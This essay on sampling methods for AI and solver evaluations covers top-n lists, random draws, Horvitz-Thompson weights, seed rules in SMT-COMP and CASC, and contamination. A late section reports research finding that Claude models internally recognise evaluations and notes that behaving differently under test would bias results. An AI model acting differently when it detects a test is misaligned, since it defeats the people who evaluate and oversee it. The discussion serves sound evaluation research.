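The assistant that succeeds 90% of the time on its 100 most common kinds of request and 60% of the time on the others has a Φ of 76%. If the evaluator tests the top 100 once each and weights the scores by p, the standard error from luck is 7.4 points, because the few most common requests carry much of the weight. A 95% interval around an observed score of 90% then reaches down to 75.5%, just far enough to include the true value. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to 2.3 points and the interval runs from about 85% to 95%. It now excludes the true value, so the extra runs have made the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer. The error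 is larger for a specialist that handles listed requests 95% of the time and solves nothing else. More runs would estimate its score more precisely at 95%, but its Φ is 50%.

A longer list reduces the bias directly. The table compares three ways to spend 1,000 runs on the 90%/60% assistant, assuming new exercises are free. The last column combines bias and luck as the square root of the sum of their squares.

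| Test | Uncovered share | Bias | Standard error from luck | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100, ten runs of each | 47% | 14.1 points | 2.3 points | 14.3 points |
| Top 1,000, one run of each | 24% | 4.9 points | 5.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Top 900, eleven runs of the ten most common and one of each of the others | 25% | 5.2 points | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |

Extending the list to 1,000 exercises halves the total error, although luck contributes more to it than it did with ten runs of each exercise. Ten times as many runs on the top 100 would still leave an error of about 14 points.

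The third test does better than the second because it repeats only the exercises whose luck matters most. With the 1/k weights, the most common request counts 900 times as much as the 900th, so an unlucky run on it does far more damage. This is an exception to one run each, and it arises because a top-n test includes every exercise once whatever its weight. (Drawing exercises at random with replacement repeats the common ones without anyone having to plan it.)

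A longer list also limits what a developer can gain by preparing for only part of it. The specialist that solves only the top 100 kinds of request, and solves them every time, scores 1.00 on the top-100 test but 0.69 on the top 1,000, again weighted by p. That is still 16 points above its Φ of 0.53. If its developer knows the longer list and prepares for all of it, the score returns to 1.00, but the system then handles 76% of use.

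## What does random sampling with replacement correct?

However long a top-n list is, the exercises below the cut-off have no chance of being in the test. Hernández-Orallo prefers to give every exercise a chance in proportion to its weight. Survey statisticians had argued for something similar long before. They call a deliberate choice of units, such as a top-n test, purposive selection. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sampling from finite populations*, a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman was seminal because it spelled out the merits of probability sampling over purposive selection.

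### The procedure

The evaluator draws one exercise from the pool with probabilities p, runs the system on it once, and records the score. The evaluator then returns the exercise to the pool and repeats the process until there are n scores. If an exercise comes up again, the system makes a new attempt. The test score is the unweighted average of the n scores.

The average score needs no weights, because common exercises already come up more often in the sample. The evaluator may not need to know p either, since picking random entries from a log of real requests draws each kind of request with its own probability, and in a customer's own words. By contrast, making a top-n list requires ranking all the kinds of request first.

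To see that the score is unbiased, take the score Rᵢ on draw i. Exercise μ comes up with probability p(μ), and the system's expected score on it is E[R(π, μ)]. Therefore

E[Rᵢ] = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)] = Φ.

Every draw has expected value Φ, so the average of any number of draws does too, whatever the system.

If every score is 0 or 1, then Rᵢ² equals Rᵢ, and the variance of one draw is E[Rᵢ²] − Φ² = Φ − Φ² = Φ(1 − Φ). The draws are independent, so the variance of their average is

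Φ(1 − Φ)/n.

The standard error is largest when Φ is 0.5, so with 100 draws it is at most 0.05. The size of the pool does not appear in the formula, so 100 draws are as precise for ten million kinds of request as for 10,000. The same limit holds if the system can earn partial credit between 0 and 1, because Rᵢ² is then at most Rᵢ.

The pool can even be infinite. Researchers often need to know the KL divergence, which measures how far two language models differ in the probabilities they give to texts. Nobody can list all possible texts, so researchers draw texts from one of the models and average the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, confirm that this average is unbiased but warn that it often has a high variance and can be negative, which the true divergence never is. These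 logarithms have no fixed limits, so no ceiling like 0.05 applies, and the same could be true of a test scored in euros.

The proof relies only on the randomness in the evaluator's draws and the system's runs, so it needs no assumption about how the exercises resemble one another. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* values sampling guarantees of this kind because they stay meaningful when systems and their users change. But these guarantees apply only to the pool the evaluator drew from, so a random sample of last year's requests estimates how well the assistant would have handled requests from that year.

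### The specialist and the generalist again

The specialist always solves the 100 most common kinds of request and never solves any others, while the generalist has an expected score of 0.8 on every kind. The table shows the effect of replacing the top-100 test with 100 random draws.

| System | Top-100 test | Expected score on 100 random draws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
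| Generalist | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The specialist led by 20 points on the list of most probable exercises but trails by 27 on average under random sampling. The standard error of the difference is 6.4 points, so the specialist would come out ahead by chance in fewer than one test in 10,000.

Random sampling also helps when nobody has prepared for the test. For the 90%/60% assistant, whose Φ is 76%, the typical error is 4.3 points with 100 random draws and about 16 points with one run of each of the top 100 exercises. Even the best of the three top-n designs that used 1,000 runs has a typical error of 5.6 points.

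Random sampling adds noise, which a top-n test of a deterministic system does not have. Suppose such a system also has a Φ of 76%. The top-100 test will have a smaller typical error than 100 random draws if the system's average scores on listed and unlisted requests differ by less than about 9 points. Unlisted requests make up 47% of use, so a gap of about 9 points puts the top-100 score off by about 4.3 points, which is the typical error of 100 random draws. But the evaluator cannot measure that gap with the top-100 test. The noise also makes it hard to separate similar systems. If two systems have true scores of 80% and 78% and each gets 100 draws, the better one will score no higher than the other about four times in ten.

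### What a developer now gains

On a top-100 test, a developer gains by fixing the 100th most common kind of request but not the 101st. With random draws from the whole pool, fixing either kind raises the expected score by that kind's share of use, so the two fixes raise it almost equally. Any change to the system changes its expected score and Φ by the same amount, so a developer who raises the expected score also improves the system for its users.

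With random sampling, developers still gain most by starting with the common requests, since mastering the most common one adds 10.2 points. They can therefore raise their scores by specialising, but only by as much as users benefit. A specialist that handles only the 100 most common kinds of request scores 53 points, and can gain the other 47 only by handling the remaining 9,900 kinds.

Random sampling does nothing to stop a developer from publishing only the luckiest of several scores.

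### What the repeats contribute

SAS's statistical software manual, *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, notes that the expected number of times an exercise comes up in n draws is n times its probability. In 100 draws, the evaluator should see the most common request about ten times, the second about five times and the tenth once. The 100th has only about a 10% chance of appearing. On average, the 100 draws include about 74 different kinds of request and about 85 pairs of draws that landed on the same kind. If all 10,000 kinds were equally likely, there would be about 0.5 such pairs, and six tests in ten would contain no repeated request.

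Random sampling with replacement mostly repeats exercises with a high probability p, where an unlucky run would distort the score most. The evaluator does not have to decide how to divide the budget among exercises.

Running the assistant afresh for every sampled request makes the score more precise. If an evaluator saved the first result for each kind of request and reused it whenever that kind came up again, the test would still be unbiased. But the standard error for the 90%/60% assistant would rise from 4.3 to 5.8 points, because one lucky or unlucky run of the most common request would count about ten times.

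Two runs of the same request also show how much the system's results vary, but about 52 of the 85 pairs come from the most common request, and about 70 from the three most common. The pairs give a fair idea of the within-exercise variance on those three but very little information about the rest of the pool, so they can't replace a pilot study that runs randomly chosen exercises twice.

### When replacement is wasteful

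In the survey, Hernández-Orallo suggests sampling with replacement only when results vary or the scoring is unreliable. In the slides *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) instead lists sampling "with replacement" as the method, on the grounds that results are "usually" non-deterministic.

For a system that always gets the same score on the same exercise, a repeated run teaches the evaluator nothing. The evaluator can look up the earlier result and count it again, so 100 draws cost only about 74 runs. But if all exercises are equally likely, it is better not to draw the same one twice. Let σ² be the variance of the scores across a pool of N exercises. The variance of the average is σ²/n with replacement and

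σ²/n · (N − n)/(N − 1)

without it. The last fraction is the finite population correction. With 100 exercises from a pool of 200, it is about one half, and a standard error of 5.0 points falls to 3.5. With 100 from a pool of 10,000, it is 0.99 and hardly matters.

The statistician Debabrata Basu thought this comparison unfair. In a 1958 paper, reprinted in DasGupta (2011), *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu*, he gives the example of a survey that counts households in villages. Travelling to the villages costs far more than choosing them, and nobody has to travel to the same village twice, so the cost depends on the number of different villages in the sample. In the pool of 200, 100 draws with replacement produce about 79 different exercises, so the fair comparison is with a sample of 79 drawn without replacement. That sample's standard error is 4.4 points, which is still lower than the 5.0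 points for the draws with replacement, though the gap is smaller. Basu objected to this comparison too, because it assumes that costs rise in proportion to the number of units.

Basu's stronger argument concerns samples already drawn with replacement. If all units are equally likely, the average over the distinct units is more precise than the average over all draws. If one exercise comes up three times in a test, the plain average counts it three times, although it deserves no more weight than any other. Raj and Khamis (1958) proved the same result in the same year, in *Some Remarks on Sampling with Replacement*. In the pool of 200, counting each exercise once also reduces the standard error from 5.0 to about 4.4 points. Korwar and Serfling (1970) showed in *On Averaging Over Distinct Units in Sampling with Replacement* that the relative benefit grows with the share of the pool in the sample.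 The benefit is negligible for 100 draws from 10,000 equally likely exercises.

Both of Basu's comparisons assume that measuring a unit twice gives the same answer, as it should with a count of households. When results vary, an average that counts each exercise once gives a single run of one exercise as much weight as three runs of another, which makes the average noisier. But if the exercises are equally likely, varying results are no reason to prefer replacement. With a between-exercise variance of 0.16 and a within-exercise variance of 0.05, 100 single runs from the pool of 200 have a standard error of 4.6 points with replacement and 3.6 without. Hernández-Orallo's reason for replacement therefore fails when probabilities are equal, though it is much stronger when p is uneven.

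### Unequal probabilities

When the probabilities are unequal, the evaluator can no longer count each exercise just once. In the assistant example, only about 28 of the 74 different kinds of request in an average sample are among the top 100. Averaging over the different kinds ignores the repeated draws of common requests, so it would give the specialist about 37%, when its Φ is 53%.

Basu derived weights that remove this bias and improve on the plain average for deterministic scores. Suppose three draws produce two different exercises, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.01. The more probable exercise gets a weight of 0.64 and the other 0.36, regardless of which was drawn twice. For larger samples, Basu found the weights "rather troublesome to compute" and expected them to be of little use in big surveys. A computer can now calculate them quickly, but the plain average is simple enough for anyone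 to check.

The plain average is a special case of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz introduced in 1943. Hansen and Hurwitz (1949), in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, summarise the earlier paper as showing that it is sometimes profitable to select units with probability proportional to their size. If an evaluator draws exercises with replacement, using probabilities q that may differ from p, the estimate of Φ is

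(1/n) · Σ p(μᵢ) · Rᵢ / q(μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the exercise on draw i. The division corrects for exercises that the evaluator draws more or less often than they deserve. If q equals p, the fraction is 1 and only the plain average remains. Because the draws are independent, the evaluator can estimate the variance of the result from the spread of the n terms. *Unequal probability sampling*, a textbook chapter, calls this formula "pretty easy to program" and suggests it as an approximation even for samples without replacement.

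Sampling without replacement needs a different estimator, because each draw changes the chances of the exercises that are left. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, supplied one. It uses the inclusion probability a(μ), which is the chance that exercise μ gets into the test at all. The estimate adds up

p(μ) · R(π, μ) / a(μ)

over the exercises in the test. It is unbiased because each exercise contributes p(μ) · R(π, μ) / a(μ) with probability a(μ) and nothing otherwise. To estimate the variance, the evaluator usually also needs the chance that each pair of exercises gets in together, and 100 exercises form 4,950 pairs.

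Inclusion probabilities are also limited: in a sample of fixed size n, they add up to n and none can exceed 1, according to *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2026). In a test of 100 requests, proportional sampling would give the most common request an inclusion probability of 10.2. The evaluator must instead always include it and redistribute the excess, which pushes other requests up to the limit. The 13 most common kinds of request are then certain to be in the test. Each counts with its own weight p, so a single run of the most common request determines 10.2% of the score, while each of the other 87 requests counts for 0.78%.

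*Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement* (Hartley and Rao, 1962) analyses a method that suggests a compromise. The evaluator lists the exercises in random order and lays them end to end on a line, giving each a length of 100 times its probability. The evaluator then picks a random starting point between 0 and 1 and moves along the line in steps of 1, taking the exercise at each stop. Hartley and Rao wanted no unit to be selected twice, which the method guarantees only if no length exceeds 1. But an evaluator can also allow several stops to fall on a long exercise and do a new run for each. The most common request would then always get ten or eleven runs, whereas with independent draws the number often varies between seven and thirteen.

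The table compares the standard errors in percentage points. (The specialist's figures in the last two rows are approximate.)

| How the evaluator spends 100 runs | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws with replacement | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 different kinds, with Horvitz–Thompson weights | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal steps along the line, with a fresh run at each stop | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The specialist always gets the same score on the same request, so the only error comes from the choice of requests, and sampling 100 different kinds reduces it most. The generalist has the same expected score on every request, so all the uncertainty about it comes from luck. Replacement works better for the generalist because it spreads the weight of the common requests over many runs. Hernández-Orallo's advice to use replacement when results vary is therefore sound for uneven weights, although equal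 steps do at least as well in this example.

In practice the difference may be small. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at the image-sharing site Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that goes to content breaking a given rule. This is an average like Φ, with each item weighted by its share of views and scored 1 if it breaks the rule. The pool can contain tens of millions of items a day, and the system is more likely to sample items that a model rates as risky, then corrects for this in the estimate.

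To avoid holding the whole pool in memory, the system gives each item a random number, divides it by the item's sampling weight and keeps the items with the smallest results. This method samples without replacement. Its exact inclusion probabilities are hard to calculate, so the system can approximate them. Dobi and colleagues found that sampling with and without replacement gave similar estimates, though variance was slightly lower without replacement. Amini and colleagues tried Horvitz–Thompson weights on texts drawn with replacement and saw no significant reduction in variance.

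An unbiased estimate can also be absurd. DasGupta retells Basu's story of a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. The owner proposes to weigh Sambo, who is about average, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, so they give Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each of the others a chance of 1 in 4,900. They draw Sambo. The Horvitz–Thompson method estimates the herd's weight by dividing Sambo's weight by 0.99, which gives barely more than the weight of one elephant. If they had drawn the big elephant Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The average estimate over all possible draws equals the herd's true weight, even though every individual estimate is far from it.

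The elephants' selection chances were unrelated to how much each elephant adds to the total. Proportional sampling with replacement avoids this problem because an exercise's chance on each draw is its weight in Φ, so no score is multiplied by 4,900 or any other factor.

### Is it the randomness or the replacement?

Random sampling protects against specialisation when every exercise in the pool has a chance of being drawn and the weights match p. Replacement does not itself add any protection. If the evaluator draws 100 times with replacement, but only from the 100 most common kinds of request, the specialist still scores 1.00. The specialist's expected score falls to 0.53 when the evaluator randomly draws 100 different kinds from the whole pool, without replacement, and applies Horvitz–Thompson weights. Replacement is a convenient way to get the weights right and to spread repeated runs sensibly.

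Individual exercises can still be predictable. The most common request appears at least once in 99.998% of tests with 100 draws, and it is certain to be in the test without replacement. A developer can prepare for it, but it accounts for only 10.2% of the score on average, which is its share of use. Requests outside the top 100 make up an average of 47 of the 100 draws, and the developer can't tell which ones will appear. The 5,000th most common request, for example, has about a 0.2% chance of appearing.

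This protection lasts only while the developer does not know which requests were drawn. A system built to solve all the requests in a leaked sample and no others would score 1.00 on it. The sample's roughly 74 different kinds of request cover about 36% of use on average, so this system would serve users worse than the specialist, which handles 53%.

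## What keeps a random draw from being predicted, steered or memorised?

A random draw protects a test only under certain conditions:

- Developers hand in their final systems before the draw.
- Neither the developers nor the evaluator can choose the seed, which is the number that starts a computer's random number generator and fixes everything it then picks.
- Systems cannot recognise exercises from surface marks, such as a file name or a serial number.
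- Nobody can repeat the draw until they like the result.
- The pool is too large, or too well hidden, for a system to learn all of it.

If a developer can still change the system after the draw, the sample is just another known list.

Whoever picks the seed determines which exercises are drawn. The developer of the specialist, which solves only the 100 most common kinds of request, can calculate its score for any seed in advance. The specialist averages 53% on 100 random requests, but if its developer tried 1,000 seeds and proposed the best one, the specialist would score about 69%.

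An evaluator can get a similar effect by drawing several samples and reporting only the best result. If the generalist's true average is 80%, its best result on ten separate samples of 100 requests will be about 86% on average.

Random sampling doesn't prevent memorisation if surface marks identify the requests. For example, if every request in the pool carries a serial number, a system can use the number to look up a stored answer and ignore the rest of the request, as the "big switch" does.

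Memorising the pool is the hardest problem, because even an honest draw doesn't prevent it. Suppose a company publishes one example of each of its 10,000 kinds of request and draws its tests from these examples. A system that has memorised good replies to all 10,000 will score 1.00 whatever the seed, but it may fail customers who word their requests differently.

The contamination experiment in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* shows how little such a score can mean. The researchers trained some of their small models on as many as 3,162 copies of all 5,000 MATH test problems. The models' accuracy fell back to the baseline when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. The full test set is only about 1.4 million tokens, which is tiny by the standards of language model training.

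### A seed from the stock exchange

SMT-COMP is a yearly contest for SMT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. For example, the conditions "greater than 3" and "less than 4" are "unsatisfiable" for whole numbers, because no whole number meets both. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) set out this year's rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, which deal carefully with the timing and the seed.

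Entrants had to submit a first version of their solver by 27 May and the final version by 10 June. The final deadline passed when 10 June had ended everywhere on Earth, at 8 a.m. on 11 June in New York. The organisers could start the contest only after the New York Stock Exchange opened at 9:30 that morning, by which time entrants could no longer change their solvers.

The seed combines numbers from the entrants with the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index. Every entrant supplies a whole number. The organisers add these up, leaving out any from their own entries, and keep the remainder after dividing by 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion). They then multiply the index's opening value by 100, drop any remaining decimals and add the result to that remainder.

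SMT-COMP's 2007 *Participants* page lists some of the numbers that entrants supplied, including 42, 21,223 and 63,432,546. If these were the only three and the index opened at 20,000.37, the current rule would give a seed of 63,453,811 + 2,000,037 = 65,453,848.

The 2007 rule, as quoted on that page, used only the entrants' numbers, so an entrant who knew all the others could have picked a number that produced any seed they wanted. The index prevents this, because nobody knows its opening value when the numbers are due. But the index alone would be fairly easy to guess. If it stood near 20,000, a move of up to 1% in either direction would leave only about 40,000 possible seeds. The entrants' numbers fix this, because if any entrant picks a number at random and keeps it secret, nobody else can predict the seed.

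The 2026 rules take the index from the date "specified in the timeline", but the timeline gives no such date. The 2025 SMT-COMP timeline did, with final solvers due on Friday 27 June and the index taken on Monday 30 June. If the organisers used the opening value from 10 June this year, an entrant who knew everyone's numbers could have calculated the seed almost a day before the deadline. The rule about when the contest may start suggests that they meant 11 June, which would be safe.

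A simpler seed can keep organisers from steering a draw, but entrants may still be able to predict it. The 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, for a related kind of solver, used the seed 2026, according to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* (2026). The organisers are unlikely to have searched for a favourable seed, because the number is such an obvious choice. But an entrant who had the selection program and its input files in advance could have worked out the draw.

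Afterwards, outsiders can check much of what SMT-COMP did. The selection program is public, and SMT-COMP (2025) published all the problems from last year's contest and the seed used to scramble them (757067271).

The organisers still make some choices that the seed does not control. Before the draw, they may remove problems they consider inappropriate or uninteresting, and shrink groups that would otherwise be over-represented. They may also split the contest into random batches and ignore unfinished batches if time runs out, although they post intermediate results as the contest runs. Entrants have to trust them not to let the standings influence these decisions.

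### How SMT-COMP chooses its problems

The contest takes its problems from SMT-LIB, a public library that sorts them into "logics" according to the kind of mathematics they use. The organisers first remove easy or unsuitable problems. In the main track, these include any that every solver solved in under a second in the contests from 2018 to 2024. The organisers then draw problems from each logic, and the number depends on the logic's size.

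| Problems in the logic | Number drawn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 300 | All of them | 200 of 200 |
| 301 to 600 | 300 | 300 of 500 |
| 601 to 1,000 | Half | 400 of 800 |
| More than 1,000 | 500, plus a tenth of the number above 1,000 | 1,400 of 10,000 |

These quotas keep the contest's computing time manageable. The 2025 contest took almost ten years of processor time, and the organisers reduced the number of problems this year.

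In logics with more than 600 problems, the program first picks one problem at random from each new family, a group of similar problems, often from one application or tool. It then fills the other places at random without replacement, with each remaining problem equally likely to be picked.

In a logic with 300 problems or fewer, every eligible problem is selected whatever the seed, and entrants know this in advance. In a logic with 10,000 problems, each has roughly a 14% chance of being selected, so preparing for one particular problem is a poor use of time, though storing the answers to all of them might still work.

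The library is small enough to memorise. Its 2025 release contains about 450,000 problems with a single question, each answered either "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". An answer takes up one bit, so all the answers would fit in about 56 kilobytes. A table that also held an eight-byte identifying code for each problem would take up less than four megabytes.

SMT-COMP tries to make such a table useless by scrambling the problems. A program removes the descriptive information from each file and slightly changes how the problem is written. The rules also forbid solvers to identify problems by their surface features. When the organisers adopted scrambling in 2006, someone objected that an adversary could easily defeat it (Stump 2006, *final rules posted*). The objection seems right, because reordering a formula does not change how many variables or multiplication signs it contains, and a few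 such counts could identify many problems. Scrambling mainly stops solvers from recognising problems by accident or with very little effort, so the contest still depends on the ban and on rivals inspecting the solvers, which the organisers make public.

The organisers considered secret problems but decided against them. Stump called the idea "an intriguing twist" but promised not to surprise entrants with new problems. This year's contest goes further by drawing from last year's library, so even the "new" families are public before the contest. Schurr (2026) explains in *Call for Benchmarks 2026* that entrants usually had only about a month between the deadline for new problems and their own, too little time to improve their solvers on them.

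This makes sense if the purpose is to get developers to work on useful problems. SMT-COMP prefers problems with a real application, so a solver that improves on them is probably more useful. But the score is weaker evidence of how the solver will do on problems outside the library.

### What CASC does differently

CASC, the contest for theorem-proving programs, holds back some of its problems. For the contest on 27 July 2026, the organisers took problems from a version of the TPTP library that they released only after the contest had started (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*). They favoured problems that were new in that version until these filled half of each category or ran out, then filled any remaining places at random from old and new problems.

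If there are enough new problems, a system that has memorised the old library and can do nothing else will solve at most half of the problems in a category. It would also need to store more than the answers, because CASC ranks systems by how many problems they solve with an acceptable proof or model.

CASC's selection also limits the number of very similar problems, so nobody can win by being good at one narrow type. Three researchers who oversee the contest supply the seed. Unlike SMT-COMP, CASC has no public formula for the seed, so entrants have to trust these researchers.

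CASC's organisers disguise its problems too, by removing comments, shuffling the order of the formulas, and swapping the two sides of some equations. Their list of changes does not include renaming the symbols, so a system could still recognise a problem by its names, unless the problem is new.

CASC bans preparing for individual problems but lets entrants tune their systems to broad classes of problem. According to the description of E, a long-standing entrant, its developer evaluated about 1,615 search strategies on various versions of TPTP and built 420 of them into the program. E sorts each new problem into a class by simple features, such as the number of clauses, and tries the strategies that worked best on that class. Entrants must explain such tuning, and the panel may disqualify a system it considers too problem-specific. This would be hard to judge from descriptions alone, so the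 new problems are a useful check on whether the tuning generalises.

The Model Checking Contest, in which programs check whether a model of a system has certain properties, also gives unseen problems extra weight. Each "surprise" model counted 13 times as much as a known one, which gave the surprise models about a third of the total weight (MCC, 2026).

### Open and secret tests

SMT-COMP and CASC differ on how much entrants should know in advance. Whiteson and colleagues describe this choice more generally in their work on evaluation overfitting, and propose testing a system on many environments drawn at random from a distribution.

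In the "open" methodology, the designer knows the distribution and can practise on any number of samples from it, but the evaluator tests the system on fresh ones. This prevents designers from tailoring a system to one environment, because they do not know which ones will come up. For example, a program that hovers a simulated helicopter might face a different wind in each trial, so a setting that is perfect for one wind will do badly on average.

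The open methodology works for the helicopter because the possible winds are endless. With 10,000 fixed exercises and stored answers, it would not protect against memorisation.

It also has a subtler weakness, which Whiteson and colleagues call "uncertainty overfitting". The published distribution may only approximate the real one, because the evaluator may have limited information about typical winds, just as a company may have only last year's log of customer requests. A designer can then fit the published distribution closely and still do badly in use.

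In the "secret" methodology, designers get a fixed set of practice environments but do not see the distribution they came from. The evaluator then tests the systems on different environments from the same distribution. A company could do this by giving suppliers 500 requests from its log and testing their systems on others. The suppliers would have to prepare for any mix of requests that could plausibly have produced those 500. The company would not have to write down M and p, since it could draw both sets from its log.

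The disadvantage is that a neutral third party has to keep the secret and run the test, because designers cannot run it themselves. That is practical in a contest, where all the systems take the test at about the same time and the organisers can publish everything afterwards. To compare a system from 2026 with one from 2030, the evaluator would have to keep the distribution hidden for four years, which Whiteson and colleagues think is probably infeasible. It may be even harder with commercial language models, because an evaluator who uses a model over the internet sends every exercise to its developer's computers.

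Whiteson and colleagues also suggest guarding against uncertainty overfitting without secrecy. The evaluator publishes a range of plausible distributions, picks one at random for each round of tests, and draws all the exercises in that round from it. For example, a company might publish ten possible mixes of customer requests. A supplier could prepare for all ten but wouldn't know in advance which one a round would use. This protects only against the uncertainty that the evaluator thought to include.

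### Generating new exercises

If a program can write new exercises whenever an evaluator needs them, there is no fixed pool to memorise. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, built such generators for 44 types of task, from adding a list of numbers to Sudoku. Each generator takes a seed and settings such as the length of the list, and a program checks the answers. The researchers put the number of possible problems at more than 10¹⁵ for each task, although they give only 10¹² for two of them. Either number is too large for anyone to store all the answers.

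Looking up answers doesn't help much on BeyondBench's hard tasks either. Web search raised GPT-5's score on them by less than 2 points, compared with a rise from 78.2% to 94.6% on 500 MATH problems.

They also tried to cheat on purpose, as Hasan and colleagues had done with HELM-lite. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on the test questions of GSM8K and MATH. For BeyondBench, they trained the model on 66,000 problems from one seed and tested it on problems from another.

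| Training material | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K test questions | The same questions | 83.2% | 99.1% |
| MATH test questions | The same questions | 52.4% | 97.8% |
| BeyondBench problems from seed 123 | BeyondBench problems from seed 42 | 36.1% | 57.4% |

The comparison is uneven because the model saw the exact test questions for GSM8K and MATH but only similar problems for BeyondBench. The results show the benefit of using fresh questions, but a fairer comparison would also have trained the model on BeyondBench's own test problems. Anyone could do that, because the generators are public and the main results all use seed 42. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a new seed produces a new test, but an evaluator has to change the seed and choose it after developers have submitted their systems.

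The 21-point gain on BeyondBench is harder to interpret. It cannot come from memorised answers if the training and test problems do not overlap. Srivastava and colleagues regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning. They have a point on these tasks, because a model that has learned to sort any list has the skill being tested.

But the practice problems came from the same generators as the test, with the same types of task and the same ranges of numbers, so the model could have learned habits that work only within those limits. It probably did not gain much from learning how to present its answers. Before training, 93% of them already matched a required format, so better formatting could account for at most about 7 of the 21 points.

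Some evidence suggests that the skills were narrow. The model's score rose from 62% to 89% on easy tasks, from 30% to 68% on medium ones and from 16% to 29% on hard ones. These final scores average 62%, but the reported average is 57%, so the size of the overall gain is uncertain. When the researchers trained the model on more hard problems and fewer easy and medium ones, it gained slightly more on hard tasks but much less on the others. They take this to mean that skills do not transfer between the levels.

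In the terms of Whiteson and colleagues, the model fitted the generators. Whether it also overfitted depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a buyer needs a system for exactly these 44 tasks, the higher score means a better system. But if the score is supposed to measure reasoning in general, as Srivastava and colleagues intend, a developer can raise it by 21 points with practice that may be of little use elsewhere. The experiment cannot show whether the practice helps elsewhere, because it tested the model only on the generators' own tasks. One way to find out would be to train a model on 34 of the tasks and test it on the other ten, where any improvement would have to come from something more general than fitting those ten generators.

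Generators also suit only some kinds of exercise. A program can produce a Sudoku and check the solution, but most of what people ask a customer assistant has no answer that a program can calculate. A generator could make a huge pool of exercises by filling templates with new names and dates, but an assistant that had learned the templates could still fail on real customers' questions.

Evaluators who cannot generate new exercises have to hide the ones they have. After finding that models remembered parts of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended password-protecting published tests and marking them with "canary strings". These are pieces of unusual text that developers can search for to remove test material from their training data, so they work only if developers choose to filter for them.

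### When the system recognises the test

New exercises prevent a system from recalling answers, but it may still recognise that it is taking a test, as Volkswagen's software did.

Language models now show signs of such recognition. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, into ordinary language. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

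Anthropic applied this method to Claude as it worked on SWE-bench Verified, the public coding test that OpenAI abandoned. On 26% of the problems, the descriptions indicated that Claude was treating the task as an evaluation. They indicated the same in less than 1% of real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used for training.

The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes include details that were not in the text. Anthropic looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements. Part of the gap may also come from the type of work, since conversations on a website differ from repairing software. A comparison with real repair jobs would be more informative. The result does not show that Claude identified which test it was taking, or that doing so raised its score.

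Anthropic reports that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. It has found only modest effects on behaviour so far, but considers the trend worth watching closely because if a system behaves differently during tests, every run is biased, even if the evaluator drew the exercises fairly. To reduce this risk, a company could take test requests straight from its log, keep the customers' wording, and mix them with ordinary requests to the assistant.

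## When does another way of choosing exercises do better than a plain random draw?

Even when nobody can predict or steer a random draw, some systems will be luckier in it than others. SMT-COMP's organisers studied this in 2013, when they evaluated the contest's methods instead of holding the contest. They ran 45 current and past solvers on every problem in the library, for a total of 1,663,478 runs (Stump, 2013, *SMT-EVAL 2013 data release*). With complete results, they could check how the rankings would have changed with a different draw.

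In *The 2014 SMT Competition*, Cok, Déharbe and Weber report that different random selections led to different winning orders in "a large fraction of samples". In *The 2013 Evaluation of SMT-COMP and SMT-LIB*, Cok, Stump and Weber (2015) call the contest's results "quite sensitive to randomness".

How often the order changes depends on how close the solvers are. Suppose one solver can solve 95% of a large library and another can solve 94%. The better solver alone solves 3% of the problems, and the other alone solves 2%. In 2012, SMT-COMP drew 200 problems at random for most divisions. With that many, the better solver would tie or lose in nearly a third of draws. With 2,000 problems, this would happen in about one draw in 40.

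Such close results were plausible. *Progress report on the 2013 SMT Evaluation* (Weber, Cok and Stump, 2013), which covers the first quarter of the problems, reports that solvers finished 97% of their runs within 25 minutes. That figure includes easy problems that the contest would have left out, but it suggests that a fairly small number of problems decided many rankings.

### Running everything

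A larger sample reduces the effect of luck, and the largest possible sample is the whole library. In 2014 the organisers ran all 67,426 eligible problems. They had prepared a random selection in case time ran out, but a new computing cluster gave them three times as many machines as expected, and the main part of the contest took about a week.

This removed the chance involved in drawing problems, but other arbitrary factors still affected the result. Solver developers can submit problems to the library, so a team could add many of a kind that its own solver handles well. The organisers lacked the data to correct for this. The contest also scrambled each problem at random, and one solver hit a bug that appeared only with that year's scrambling. The ranking also depended on the time limit. On 2,488 problems about fixed-length binary numbers, the solver Yices2 had solved the most after half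 a second, CVC4 after ten seconds and Boolector after 40 minutes.

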